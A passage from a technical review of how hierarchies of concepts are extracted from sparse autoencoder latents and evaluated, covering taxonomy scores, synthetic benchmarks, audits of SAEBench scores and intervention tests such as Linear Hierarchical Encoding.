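| Ancestor pairs | 7 | 6 | 10 | 6/7 = 0.86 | 6/10 = 0.60 |

Both scores are standard in research on building taxonomies automatically. *End-to-End Reinforcement Learning for Automatic Taxonomy Induction* (2018), for example, reports both and describes the direct one as stricter.

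The direct score treats two different errors alike. The edge from organism to bird only skips a level, since a bird is an organism, but the edge from animal to tree is false. The ancestor score distinguishes the two, but it gives too much credit for pairs that include the root. Five of the six correct pairs have organism as the ancestor, and a concept placed anywhere under the root would produce such a pair. If a method attached all six other concepts directly to organism, its ancestor precision would be 6/6 and its recall 6/10, for an F1 of 0.75. That is higher than the 0.71 of the hierarchy above, although the method would have found no structure. Without the pairs that include the root, our example has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1/4, and the flat hierarchy has no pairs left.

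The ancestor score is more useful for detecting mistakes near the top of the hierarchy. Suppose one method's only mistake is to put plant under animal, and another's is to put fish under plant. Each gets five of six edges right. But the first mistake also makes flowers and trees into animals, so it adds three false ancestor pairs, while the second adds one. *SPARROW* (2026), which builds large taxonomies, reports the ancestor score for this reason.

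When a concept has no latent, the direct edges can be impossible to get right. If the SAE had no animal latent, the best place for bird would be directly under organism. We can allow for this by contracting the reference to the matched concepts, as Nava and Wyart did with WordNet. In our example, this removes fish and raises direct recall from 3/6 to 3/5. We then have to account for the missing concept in a separate coverage figure. *Controlled Knowledge Engineering for Taxonomy Induction with Tool-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) reports coverage separately, along with whether the output is a valid tree, in which every concept except the root has one parent and no path loops back. Validity is weak evidence of accuracy, since our example is a valid tree even though it puts "tree" under "animal".

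### Comparing the score with chance

We can judge whether an ancestor precision of 0.86 is high by working out what the same tree would score with shuffled labels. We keep its shape and shuffle the concept names within each depth of the reference. Plant and animal may swap with each other, and flower, tree, bird and fish may trade places, with one of the four always left out.

The two edges from organism to plant and animal remain correct after every shuffle, and the third edge from organism is always wrong. Each of the other two edges is correct half the time. The shuffled trees therefore average three correct edges. They also average six correct ancestor pairs, and the extracted tree matches both averages. Two thirds of the shuffles do at least as well as the method, so the extracted tree gives no evidence that the method can distinguish plants from animals.

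A larger tree can provide such evidence, but its edges are not independent. If an animal latent is poor, the edges to all its children may fail together. Suppose that each parent has $m$ children and that success on sibling edges has a correlation of $\rho$. The variance of the average score is then larger than for independent edges by a factor of

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho.$$

With 100 parents, ten children each and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 5.5, so 1,000 edges carry as much information as about 180 independent ones. If 70 per cent of the edges are correct, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 7 percentage points instead of 3.

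We can estimate the uncertainty without assuming a value for the correlation by resampling whole subtrees. We draw subtrees at random with replacement until we have as many as we started with, recalculate the score, and repeat this many times. *Constructing Taxonomies from Pretrained Language Models* (2020) also uses the subtree as its unit, averaging precision, recall and F1 over held-out subtrees. Errors may still be correlated across small subtrees, so it is better to cut the tree near the top. With only four to six top branches, as in the hierarchies of Sakata and colleagues, no resampling method can give a precise margin of error.

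We should also repeat the extraction from several random starting points, because each training run produces a different SAE. Grandien and colleagues trained most of their SAEs three times and found that the size of the graph hardly changed. Their standard SAE had an average of 2,120 latents in its graph, with a standard deviation of 42. They conclude that the structures are not sensitive to training, but graphs of the same size can have quite different edges. If we matched the latents to reference concepts, we could count how many edges appear in all three runs.

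### Scores that don't need a reference hierarchy

Grandien and colleagues wanted scores that work even when there is no suitable reference. They ask what any hierarchy from general to specific should look like, and derive seven requirements. The first is that each latent should represent a concept people can understand. Instead of measuring this directly, they use the monosemanticity score, which is the average similarity between the inputs that activate a latent, weighted by how strongly they activate it:

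$$s_m(f) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \tilde{a}_f(x_i)\,\tilde{a}_f(x_j)\,\text{sim}(e(x_i), e(x_j))}{\sum_{i,j} \tilde{a}_f(x_i)\,\tilde{a}_f(x_j)}$$

Here $\tilde{a}_f(x)$ is the activation of latent $f$ on input $x$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The vector $e(x)$ represents the input, and sim is cosine similarity. A latent for owls should score higher than one for animals, because pictures of owls resemble each other more than pictures of animals in general do.

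The table gives the other six requirements. In the formulas, $a_p$ and $a_c$ are the activations of a parent and its child, and $\bar{e}_c$ is the weighted average vector of the 20 inputs that activate the child most.

| Requirement | Formula | What it should mean for animal and bird |
|---|---|---|
| Abstractness | 1 if $s_m(p) < s_m(c)$, otherwise 0 | inputs for animal are more varied than inputs for bird |
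| Sibling similarity | average of $\text{sim}(\bar{e}_c, \bar{e}_{c'})$ over pairs of children | bird and fish have something in common |
| Activation implication | $P(a_p > 0 \mid a_c > 0)$ | animal is active whenever bird is |
| Activation dominance | $P(a_p \geq a_c \mid a_p > 0,\ a_c > 0)$ | animal is at least as strongly active as bird |
| Refinement frequency | $P(\text{some } a_c > 0 \mid a_p > 0)$ | when animal is active, so is bird, fish or another child |
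| Conditional correlation | Spearman's correlation between $a_p$ and the largest $a_c$, where some $a_c > 0$ | animal becomes more active as its most active child does |

Activation dominance and conditional correlation are intended to detect soft absorption, which weakens the parent without silencing it. Suppose that every bird activation contains the animal direction $a$ at strength 1 and the direction specific to birds, $b$, at a strength $s$ that varies. If the bird latent has the direction $b + \delta a$, it already supplies $\delta s$ of the animal direction, so the animal latent fires at

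$$a_p = 1 - \delta s.$$

With $\delta = 0.5$, the animal latent falls from 0.8 to 0.2 as $s$ rises from 0.4 to 1.6. The more clearly the input shows a bird, the less active the animal latent is, and the correlation is −1.

Dominance is a less reliable sign of absorption because a child can reasonably be more active than its parent. Grandien and colleagues give the example of an egg picture, for which the model's confidence may be higher for the egg than for the chicken. They therefore expect dominance to hold on average but not for every input.

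A graph can also score well on some of these measures and still be meaningless. In one experiment, the graph for a matching pursuit SAE was built from masked cosine similarity, which measures how similar two latents' activation strengths are on inputs where one of them is active. Dominance was 0.94, and sibling similarity was 0.80, compared with 0.65 for latents in general. But abstractness was 0.03 and activation implication was 0.12, so the parents were less varied than their children and usually inactive when the children were active.

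To check whether the scores were meaningful, the researchers applied them to the known ImageNet hierarchy, using class labels in place of latents. Abstractness was 0.94 and sibling similarity was 0.86. The abstractness score is therefore high for a correct hierarchy, but it would probably be high for a nonsensical one too. If we grouped trout, teapots and buses under a made-up parent, its pictures would still be more varied than pictures of teapots alone. Sibling similarity should be lower for such a group, but it is hard to tell whether 0.86 is high without knowing the score for unrelated classes.

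A stronger check would be to damage the known hierarchy step by step and see whether the scores fall. *Reference-Free Evaluation of Taxonomies* (2025) did this for other scores. Two of them tracked F1 against the correct taxonomy to some extent. One compares closeness in meaning with closeness in the taxonomy, and the other uses a language model to check whether each edge makes sense.

### Results for six types of SAE on images

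Grandien and colleagues compared six types of SAE, all trained on activations from images. The activations came from three models: CLIP, DINOv2 (a Meta model trained only on images), and Gemma 4 E2B (a small Google model that also handles text). They gave Gemma images without text and used only the activations at the image positions. The study is the most thorough comparison of extracted hierarchies so far, but none of its results are about text.

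The table gives the graphs for CLIP, averaged over training runs. The top latents count as the first level.

| SAE type | Latents in the graph | Edges | Parents | Latents at the third level or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (TopK) | 2,120 | 3,011 | 225 | 80 |
| Separate groups with different sparsity | 974 | 2,641 | 168 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 1,683 | 99 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 6,170 | 1,372 | 1,147 |
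| Matching pursuit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Muchane and colleagues | 6,137 | 5,776 | 361 | 0 |

Most of the graphs have little below the second level. A hierarchy with only two levels can place "owl" under "bird" or under "animal", but it can't show the path from animal through bird to owl. Muchane and colleagues fixed their design at two levels, so its depth is not a finding. The graphs for DINOv2 and Gemma 4 were mostly smaller, but the differences between SAE types were similar. The researchers conclude that the main difficulty is how SAEs are trained, not the models.

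The standard SAE did surprisingly well on meaning. Its graph covered about a third of its latents and had high abstractness and sibling similarity, but its low dominance and conditional correlation suggest soft absorption. (Activation implication was high for all the graphs built from co-activation, because the method only draws an edge where implication is at least about 0.9.) In every type of SAE, many parents' activations fell as their children's rose, even though each type's average correlation was positive. Soft absorption therefore seems widespread, and the Matryoshka designs only partly reduce it.

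The Matryoshka SAE with nested sparsity had the deepest graph and the best co-activation scores overall. It grouped various birds together and divided chickens into roosters, hens and eggs. On CLIP it also put billiards and swimming pools under one parent, apparently because of the word "pool", and placed angels among the birds, perhaps because of their wings. But part of its depth may come from near-duplicates. For about 1,700 of its 3,341 latents on CLIP, the latent and its closest sibling both fired on more than half of the inputs that activated either. Near-duplicates raise sibling similarity and refinement frequency without adding new concepts. Parents and children also differed clearly in abstractness only between the first two levels.

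The explicitly hierarchical design from Muchane and colleagues had an abstractness score near zero. Random latents would score 0.5, so its children almost always fired on more varied pictures than their parents did, the opposite of what a hierarchy needs. The score can't distinguish a latent for a general concept from one that fires on unrelated pictures, since both have varied inputs. Several other results suggest that the children were mostly noise. Their monosemanticity scores were close to random, and for some children, even the most activating pictures had no visible theme. On CLIP, the average similarity between pairs of the SAE's latents was 0.85, against roughly 0.6 for most other types of SAE, as we would expect if many latents responded to a random mix of pictures.

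The failure may not carry over to text. Muchane and colleagues developed the design on Gemma 2 2B and published many child latents with clear meanings. They also used a different number of children and different sparsity settings.

### A direct comparison with ImageNet

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, compared latents with a reference hierarchy directly. They trained an SAE with 12,288 latents on each of the 40 layers of DINOv2 and recorded which of ImageNet's 1,000 classes activated each latent. If $C$ is that set of classes, $h$ is the lowest WordNet concept that lies above all of them, and $L(h)$ is the set of all ImageNet classes under $h$, they define

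$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|C|}{|L(h)|}.$$

They also measured the height of $h$, which is the average number of steps from the classes in $C$ up to $h$. In the organism example, a latent that fires on bird and fish has animal as its lowest common ancestor, a coverage of 2/2 and a height of 1. A latent that fires on bird and flower has organism as its lowest common ancestor, a coverage of 2/4 and a height of 2.

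At layer 24, most latents fired either on a single class or on many unrelated ones. One exception fired on seven bird species, with a coverage of 0.12. By layer 36, 90 latents fired on more than one class and had a coverage of 1, including latents for whales, sharks and rays, woodwind instruments, and warships. The paper's results show that later layers match the hierarchy better, which contradicts the claim in its discussion that early layers do.

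These latents match real WordNet categories, but they make up less than 1 per cent of the SAE. Some of the categories are also very small. For full coverage, the whale latent had to respond only to killer whales and grey whales. Members of such small categories usually look alike, so a latent that responds to a particular shape could reach full coverage. To test whether the model groups things by kind as well as by appearance, we could look at categories whose members look different, such as musical instruments.

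A single stray class can also sharply lower coverage. If a latent fired on all 59 of ImageNet's bird classes and on airliners, the lowest common ancestor would include nearly everything, and coverage would fall from 1 to about 0.06. Olson and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Matching each latent to the concept with the highest F1 would largely solve it, because the latent would still have an F1 of 0.99 for "bird".

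Their test scores latents one at a time, without edges between them. A latent for whales and another for mammals could both have full coverage even if the mammal latent never fired on whales. To test whether the SAE links them, we would have to extract edges and score them as in the organism example.

### The closest tests on text

Co-activation is harder to count in text than in whole images. A picture of an owl gives one set of activations, so the latents for owl and animal either fire together or don't. In a text, the owl latent may fire on the word "owl" and the animal latent a few words later. Counting co-activation by token would miss the edge between them, while counting it by sentence would also link concepts that only share a topic.

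Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, compared several designs on text in layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B. They regard a reliable true hierarchy as unavailable for real activations, so they tested whether each edge met three conditions:

- The relation between parent and child also holds on new activations.
- The child improves the reconstruction beyond what its parents achieve.
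- A language model, given labels for the latents but not told which method produced the edge, judges that the relation makes sense.

Their own design lets a latent have several parents and chooses them together. The table gives the percentage of edges that passed. The last column also includes latents with several parents, where the method allows them.

| Method | Judged meaningful, single parent | Met all three conditions |
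|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | 77 | 70 |
| Standard SAE, edges found afterwards | 69 | 41 |
| Luo and colleagues | 57 | 51 |
| Matryoshka SAE, edges found afterwards | 30 | 25 |
| Cao and colleagues | 23 | 19 |

The first two conditions favour Shen and colleagues' method because they resemble the criteria it uses to select edges. The language model's judgement is more independent, and on that measure the standard SAE came fairly close to their method. The standard SAE's edges came from a search over the same kinds of graph, so much of the improvement in meaning may come from how the edges are chosen rather than from the new training.

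These percentages also measure only precision, so a method that reported a few safe edges and missed all the others could score very well. In Shen and colleagues' graph, 65 per cent of the latents had no edges. Some of the edges also express a relation other than "is a kind of". One latent for appellants in court cases had parents for appeals, forms of the word "appeal" and parties to a lawsuit. All three parents were active on 91 per cent of the tokens where it fired, so the link is real, but an appellant is not a kind of appeal.

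The poor result for Cao and colleagues' design contrasts with their own test on GPT-2 small, where it found more hierarchical pairs than the Matryoshka, matching pursuit and standard SAEs. They accepted a pair if the parent and the child were both among the five latents closest to the direction of a probe for the child's concept. The two studies used different models and criteria, and without a reference hierarchy we can't tell which ranking is closer to the truth.

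Zhang and colleagues used WordNet on text, but scored families of concepts rather than edges. Each family had a parent concept and four to ten children. They used these families in Pythia-160m, a small language model, to test their formula for the sparsity penalty above which one parent latent replaces its children.

Their first, preregistered measure was the share of a family's examples on which the same latent was the most active. It had a correlation of +0.41 with the predicted threshold, although the theory required a negative one, mostly because of family size. Even if every child has its own latent, the most common latent accounts for about a quarter of the examples in a family with four children but only a tenth in a family with ten. The predicted threshold also falls as families grow, so the two correlate positively regardless of what the SAE has learned.

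They then used 50 families to develop a new measure that compares how well the SAE's directions match a family's shared direction with how well they match the individual children's directions. They controlled for family size and fixed every choice before applying the measure to new families. The correlations were in the predicted direction, at −0.61 in layer 6 (75 families) and −0.91 in layer 11 (41 families). They also replaced the children with random children from other families 500 times, and none of these versions gave as strong a result.

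This is good evidence that the SAE's directions reflect real WordNet families and not just groups of a certain size. But the random families were not matched for word frequency or spelling similarity, which could explain part of the difference. The measure also averages over each family, so it can't show which children the SAE places under the right parent.

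## Why success on synthetic data is not enough

Synthetic activations let us score an extraction method against a list of true edges, which real activations lack. But a good score is weaker evidence than a bad one. A method that fails on data built to suit it will probably fail on a real model too. A method that passes will work on a real model only if the model's activations resemble the synthetic ones.

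Failing a synthetic test is stronger evidence than passing one, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that half of all methods work on real models, that 95 per cent of these pass the synthetic test, and that 60 per cent of the other methods also pass because the data are easy. A method that fails the test then has an 11 per cent chance of working on a real model, while one that passes has a 61 per cent chance, only a little better than the 50 per cent we started with. For a pass to be more informative, the synthetic data would have to contain the difficulties that make bad methods fail on real models.

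### What the generator assumes

SynthSAEBench, the largest of the synthetic benchmarks, depends on several assumptions that may not hold in a real model.

| In the synthetic data | In a real model | How a pass could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Every feature is one straight direction | Some features may be curved or need several dimensions | An SAE might split a curved feature into latents that look like parents and children |
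| Every child has one parent | Goldfish are both fish and pets | A method that can find only one parent loses nothing |
| A child never fires without its parent | An activation for "owl" may contain no organism feature | A strict co-activation threshold costs a good SAE nothing |
| Siblings never fire together | Birds and fish appear in the same texts | The SAE never has to separate siblings that are active at once |
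| The designer chooses the number of features and their frequencies | Nobody knows either | The SAE may have room for levels that it would miss in a real model |

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso matched the average length of their synthetic activations to those in layer 10 of a small Pythia model. They acknowledge that they had no such guide for the number of features, the strength of the correlations or the amount of hierarchy. They also warn that real networks may do things nobody has thought to model.

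Researchers can relax most of these assumptions by changing the benchmark's settings, but the assumption that features are straight directions is harder to replace. *From Flat to Hierarchical* cites evidence that some real features don't fit it. The days of the week, for example, appear to need several dimensions. In a simple copying task, a recurrent network (an older type than the transformers behind today's language models) stored information in "onion-like" layers that no linear probe could read.

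A curved feature could produce a false hierarchy. Suppose a model represents the seven days of the week as evenly spaced points on a circle centered at zero. Their vectors sum to zero, so the plane of the circle contains no direction that all seven share, and a "day of the week" latent would have to come from outside that plane. An SAE might cover the circle with latents for overlapping arcs. If one latent fires from Monday to Wednesday and another only on Tuesday, the Tuesday latent never fires without the broader one. Their conditional co-activation is therefore 1, and the usual rule draws an edge between them, although the model represents a cycle. To measure this error, we could add circles with no edges to the synthetic data and count the edges the method finds. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso hope to add curved features, but expect it to be hard to score SAEs on them.

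They also point out that SAEs perform poorly even when every feature is a straight direction, and conclude that the limiting factor is the SAEs and their training, not the linear representation hypothesis. Their results show that curved features can't be the only problem. But the benchmark contains no curved features, so it can't measure how much harm such features do in a real model.

### One method on three kinds of data

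Matching pursuit, the SAE design that picks latents one at a time, did very well in one synthetic experiment and badly in later tests. *From Flat to Hierarchical* describes the experiment, which used 20 features in 20 dimensions. There were three parents with three children each, and eight features with no parent or children. Siblings never fired together, and activations contained 1.36 features on average. The researchers first made all the feature directions perpendicular, then made directions within a level overlap, with correlations of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9.

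With no overlap, matching pursuit recovered every direction and activation strength. The standard and BatchTopK SAEs absorbed the parents' directions into the children. The Matryoshka SAE sometimes avoided this, but it pushed siblings' directions apart, and two of the four runs shown failed. Matching pursuit was still perfect at a correlation of 0.3 and partly successful at 0.6. At 0.9 it kept the levels separate but lost the similarity between siblings.

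This is an unusually easy setting for matching pursuit. When the true directions are perpendicular, the inner product of an activation with each direction is exactly that feature's strength. Once the SAE has learned the directions, it can pick the strongest feature and subtract it without changing the others. After one or two steps nothing is left, and it stops. The data also have perpendicular levels, the structure this design favours. The paper acknowledges this and presents the design as a tool for a particular kind of structure, not as a better SAE in general.

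In SynthSAEBench, by contrast, the SAE has only a quarter as many latents as features. After the SAE subtracts the features it has learned, the remainder still contains features it has no latents for. If the remainder points in a random direction, its cosine with the closest of 4,096 random latents is about 0.13. Another step of matching pursuit then activates a latent whose feature is absent, because doing so still removes about 1.7 per cent of the remainder's squared length. This would explain why matching pursuit reconstructed activations best on that benchmark but recovered features poorly.

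The pattern was similar on CLIP's image activations. Grandien and colleagues found that matching pursuit left 6 per cent of the variation unexplained, compared with 11 to 14 per cent for the other five types of SAE, yet its hierarchy graph was empty. They suggest that subtracting one latent's contribution leaves less for similar latents to explain, so similar latents fire together less often. But if a parent's direction is perpendicular to its child's, subtracting one doesn't weaken the other. Their explanation therefore works only if the latents for related concepts have overlapping directions, which would mean the SAE had not learned the perpendicular levels that made the small experiment easy.

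Implementation differences could also matter. Grandien and colleagues always ran 64 steps, whereas the original experiment stopped when the remainder's length fell below 0.05 or the set of active latents stopped changing. A typical feature in that experiment had a strength of 1.5, so a remainder of length 0.05 has about 0.1 per cent of the feature's squared length. On CLIP, 64 steps still left 6 per cent of the variation, so a threshold that strict would have required more than 64 steps. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also ran a fixed number of steps, because stopping early complicates training and nobody had shown that it improves results.

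A more serious concern is that Grandien and colleagues' procedure for building the graph would return an empty graph in the small synthetic experiment, even if the SAE had recovered the hierarchy perfectly. Each parent has only three children, which is too few to meet the procedure's minimum of five descendants. In an SAE with 20 latents, a single child would also reach the 5 per cent limit on children.

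So an empty graph alone is weak evidence that an SAE has learned no hierarchy. On CLIP, however, the limit on children was about 300, and lowering the co-activation threshold produced an extremely small graph at best. With activations from Gemma 4, two of three training runs produced a single parent with its children, and the third produced nothing. The pruning rules are therefore probably not the main reason the graphs are empty or nearly empty, although counting the edges before pruning would show whether the rules removed any small families.

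*From Flat to Hierarchical* also tested matching pursuit on several image models and on a tiny language model trained on children's stories. It measured reconstruction and how much the latents active on the same input overlap, but it did not score any edges. The latents overlapped less than in other SAEs. We should expect this with or without a hierarchy, because each step leaves a remainder perpendicular to the latent it has just used. To find out what went wrong on CLIP, researchers could repeat the small experiment and change one thing at a time, first by using more features than dimensions.

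### An audit of the scores

Researchers often check a synthetic result against scores from real models, but those scores may be unreliable too. Chanin audited six of them from SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs. Two are versions of probing, which measures how well a few latents can classify texts. Two measure how removing latents affects classifiers. Of the last two, one depends on written descriptions of latents and the other on edits to a model's answers.

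For the synthetic part of the audit, Chanin built versions of the probing and removal tests that use known features. A score that works should rise with the true quality of an SAE, so the perfect SAE should rank first and the damaged ones, with random weights or shuffled directions, should rank near the bottom. Chanin also ran some tests on features too rare for the SAEs to have learned, where scores should not track quality.

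Targeted probe perturbation (TPP), one of the two removal tests, comes closest to testing hierarchy. It trains a classifier for each of four siblings and removes the latents that matter most to one classifier. If each sibling has its own latents, that classifier should get much worse and the other three should hardly change. The other removal test, spurious correlation removal (SCR), is the one that ranked 11 trained SAEs above the perfect one. For the 35 trained SAEs, the table gives each score's rank correlation with MCC, which measures how well an SAE has recovered the true directions.

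| Score | Features the SAE should have learned | Features too rare for it |
|---|---|---|
| Probing with 16 latents, single features | +0.49 | +0.19 |
| Probing with 16 latents, combinations of features | +0.87 | −0.22 |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | −0.03 | +0.42 |
| TPP, 500 latents removed | +0.60 | +0.71 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | +0.65 | too few examples |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | −0.64 | too few examples |

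At TPP's usual setting of 10 latents, its scores were unrelated to SAE quality on the features it should measure, but somewhat related on features the SAEs should not have. Both removal tests also failed on a real model, so their failures on synthetic data were a good warning. Chanin trained four SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, and with 500 latents removed, both scores fell as training went on.

The successes were less dependable. SCR with 10 latents removed correlated with quality at +0.65 in the standard synthetic data, +0.90 in a version with more variable feature strengths, and −0.10 in one where features fired 1.5 times as often. These figures are rough, because each new version had only five trained SAEs and a random ordering of five reaches +0.90 about 4 per cent of the time. Still, if Chanin had used only the version with more variable strengths, SCR would have looked excellent at that setting.

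Chanin could not test the other two scores on synthetic data. Automated interpretation, which checks whether a written description of a latent predicts when the latent fires, needs text. RAVEL, which edits one fact about an entity and checks whether the others change, needs a language model that gives answers.

To test the description score and RAVEL, Chanin damaged an SAE trained on Gemma 2 2B instead. Shuffling the latents' directions left the description score at 0.79, because that score depends only on when latents fire. Random weights lowered it only to 0.69. RAVEL was more sensitive, falling from 0.70 to 0.29 in both cases.

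This matters for hierarchies because labels such as "bird" usually come from descriptions of this kind. Synthetic data can show whether an edge joins the right two features, but not whether their labels are right. The audit also left out the absorption test, which measures one specific failure instead of overall quality. So we don't know how closely the score most relevant to missing parents matches the ground truth.

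### Patterns shared with real models

The best argument for trusting synthetic results is that they resemble results from real models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso list five patterns that appear in both. Reconstruction quality does not match latent quality in Matryoshka SAEs, and the same is true of matching pursuit SAEs. Trained probes outperform latents, recall trades off against precision, and BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs perform almost equally well.

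They conclude that performance on their benchmark transfers to real models. The resemblance is some evidence for this, since a generator with nothing in common with real activations would be unlikely to reproduce all five patterns. But some of the patterns have general causes. Letting a detector fire more often usually raises recall and lowers precision, whatever it detects. And with five designs to compare, two tests would rank the same one first a fifth of the time by chance.

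Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also varied the correlations, firing rates, feature strengths and tree depth, and the overall pattern stayed the same. They present this as a sign of stability. However, if shallow and deep trees give the same ranking, we can't use that ranking to determine which kind of tree a real model has.

The rankings from real models are also uncertain. In Chanin's audit, different scores agreed moderately when the SAEs were very different, with an average rank correlation of 0.44, but the average was only 0.08 for four similar Matryoshka SAEs. Agreement between synthetic and real rankings can therefore support a claim about a large difference between designs, such as the weakness of matching pursuit, but it gives little support to a claim of a small improvement.

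None of the five patterns involves edges. To test whether results about hierarchies transfer, researchers could extract hierarchies with many different SAEs, score the edges on synthetic data and against WordNet, and correlate the two sets of scores. Even a high correlation would show only that SAEs that score better on synthetic data also tend to score better against WordNet. The best SAE might still get most of its edges wrong on a real model.

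### Real networks with a partly known answer

Researchers can narrow the gap by training an actual network in which they know part of the answer. One way is to build in a known algorithm, as in the set of transformers called InterpBench. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that InterpBench isn't directly suited to testing SAEs. Such models usually perform small artificial tasks. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) objects that these models don't process natural language, so it is unclear whether findings about them apply to real models.

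Its alternative is a transformer trained on natural language but designed to have interpretable units. Researchers can then compare what an SAE finds with these known units. The project released 35 models that vary in width and sparsity, and used them to compare SAEs with transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input. This approach uses real text, but it doesn't provide a list of edges between concepts. A network designed to have interpretable units may also organise its concepts differently from an ordinary one.

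Another way is to train an ordinary model on text generated from a known hierarchy. The best recent example is an experiment by Sobotka and colleagues from October 2026. They invented eight entities that form a binary tree with seven categories, each with two properties. They put the entities and properties into 30 sentence templates, such as one stating that a "bisder" "chubbles bragely". For 5,000 training steps, they added four sequences of these sentences to every 28 sequences of ordinary text. The invented text made up about 2 to 4 per cent of the tokens.

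Perfect recovery by chance is unlikely, because a balanced binary tree can arrange eight entities in 315 ways. The experiment also avoids many of the assumptions behind synthetic activations, because the model learned its own representation by predicting text, as it would in normal training. Nobody chose the directions, made them straight or decided when each feature should fire.

The hierarchy in the text may still differ from the one in the model, so it makes sense to test what the model has learned before blaming an extraction method for an error. Sobotka and colleagues' measure of generalisation could serve this purpose. For an entity $E$, let $P$ be a property that the model has seen only with $E$'s sibling, and let $C_1, \ldots, C_n$ be properties that it has seen only with entities from other categories. The measure, averaged over several sentence templates, is

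$$\log p(P \mid E) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(C_i \mid E).$$

A positive value means the model extends properties to siblings more readily than to other entities. If the value is near zero, the model may have memorised the sentences without learning the categories, so a failure to extract the hierarchy would be weak evidence against the method.

In another experiment, they trained models on one hierarchy and then on a second that sorted the same names into different categories. Generalisation along the old hierarchy faded, but the models learned the new one less well than models that had never seen the old one. After such training, it can be unclear which hierarchy a test should find. Ordinary text also classifies things in more than one way, with fish as animals in some passages and food in others, so a model trained on it may have no single hierarchy to recover.

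Sobotka and colleagues recovered the hierarchy by clustering and did not test an SAE. Clustering needs only the similarities between entities, which word counts would already provide. The text is designed so that siblings share all six inherited properties, entities from neighbouring pairs share four, and the rest share two, so a table of which properties appear with which names would give the same tree.

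The model may therefore have no feature for any category. Clustering would recover the hierarchy perfectly even if each entity's activation were just a sum of directions for its properties. The text also never names the categories, so no word corresponds to such a feature. To look for category features, researchers could train an SAE on the model's activations, including many from the invented text, and check whether any latent fires on both members of a pair in sentences that mention none of their shared properties. The same search in models trained without shared properties would show how often such latents appear by chance. With only eight entities the result would be rough, so a larger invented hierarchy would make a better test.

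## Testing whether the model uses the hierarchy

An extracted hierarchy could match every edge in WordNet and still have no effect on the model's output. Suppose the activation for "owl" contains a bird direction, but the model has also memorised that owls have feathers. If the model uses the memorised fact in its later layers to answer questions about feathers, the bird direction is a by-product of training, although a probe would still find it. Testing whether the model uses the direction requires an intervention.

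Research on grammar suggests that models often fail to use information they contain. Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, studied sentences such as "Mary promised John to leave", where a model has to work out who will leave. Across seven models, probes recovered the right answer at least as often as the models gave it. The difference was mostly in sentences like this one, where the nearest noun, John, is the wrong answer. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) found that the accuracy of grammar probes did not predict how well models performed on targeted grammar tests.

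### How Linear Hierarchical Encoding works

Sakata and colleagues have run the most thorough intervention tests on hierarchies so far, using a method they call Linear Hierarchical Encoding (LHE). For the pair Tokyo and Japan in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, the method works as follows.

1. Run the model on a prompt that asks for Tokyo's parent. Record $s$, the activation at the last token of "Tokyo" in layer 12, and $o$, the average activation over the tokens of "Japan" in layer 21.
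2. Measure how small changes in $s$ would change $o$ if the rest of the prompt stayed the same. The result is a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian. Averaging the Jacobians and their offsets over eight training pairs gives a linear map from child to parent:

$$o \approx Ws + b$$

3. Invert the map, to go from the parent's activation back to the layer of the child. Many directions in $s$ hardly affect $o$, and a full inverse would magnify them enormously. LHE therefore inverts only the 160 strongest components of $W$. This low-rank inverse is written $W^{\dagger}$.
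4. Compute $W^{\dagger}(o - b)$ for several places in Japan, average the results and scale the average to length 1. This gives the concept direction $v_{\text{Japan}}$.

The researchers use these directions to decode a city's parent, by inner product, and to edit it. For an edit, they change the activation $h$ at the last token of "Tokyo" in every layer:

$$h \leftarrow h + \beta\,\|h\|\,(v_{\text{France}} - v_{\text{Japan}})$$

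They chose the strength $\beta$ separately for each model, using branches of the hierarchy that were not in the final test. For Llama 3.1 8B it was 0.085. An edit succeeds if the model then gives "France" a higher probability than "Japan".

The map comes from the model's own computation, so its directions are more likely to affect the output than directions fitted only to labels. The results on Llama 3.1 8B support this. LHE found the right parent for 75 per cent of the test items, and 56 per cent of its edits succeeded. The corresponding figures were 55 and 35 per cent for a linear classifier, and 40 and 16 per cent for a baseline that averages the activations of each parent's children.

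### Results on four models and five domains

The table gives the percentages for decoding accuracy and then edit success, for the relations that all four models answered correctly in the filtering quiz.

| | Locations | Research topics | Persons | Organisations | Organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 76 / 63 | 69 / 14 | 92 / 69 | 96 / 75 | 90 / 65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70 / 65 | 53 / 12 | 88 / 64 | 96 / 52 | 75 / 53 |
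| Qwen3 8B | 77 / 55 | 62 / 19 | 92 / 46 | 98 / 52 | 81 / 35 |
| Qwen3 14B | 76 / 55 | 58 / 12 | 85 / 25 | 90 / 46 | 80 / 12 |

The shuffled labels and random directions described earlier scored below 2 per cent in every model. The random directions show that the size of the edit isn't enough to explain its effect, but they are easy to beat, because a random direction would favour France over Japan only by chance. The linear classifier, which scored 35 per cent, is a more demanding comparison.

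The standard for a successful edit is also fairly low, since "France" only has to rank above "Japan", not every other answer. In a related test on Llama 3.1 8B, the intended parent was the model's top choice in 31 per cent of cases after the edit, up from 1 per cent before. When the researchers applied the edits to items with a third parent, such as German cities in an edit from Japan to France, the model also got wrong 21 per cent of the answers it had previously got right.

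The largest consistent gap between decoding and use is for research topics. Fitting a single map to all five domains also produced a gap. On Llama 3.1 8B, decoding accuracy fell from 75 to 66 per cent, while edit success fell from 56 to 36 per cent. Some of what makes a parent decodable is therefore shared by cities, people and animals, but the directions that change the output depend more on the domain.

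### The low score for organisms in Qwen3 14B

The most striking gap, 80 against 12 per cent for organisms in Qwen3 14B, seems to depend heavily on two details of the test.

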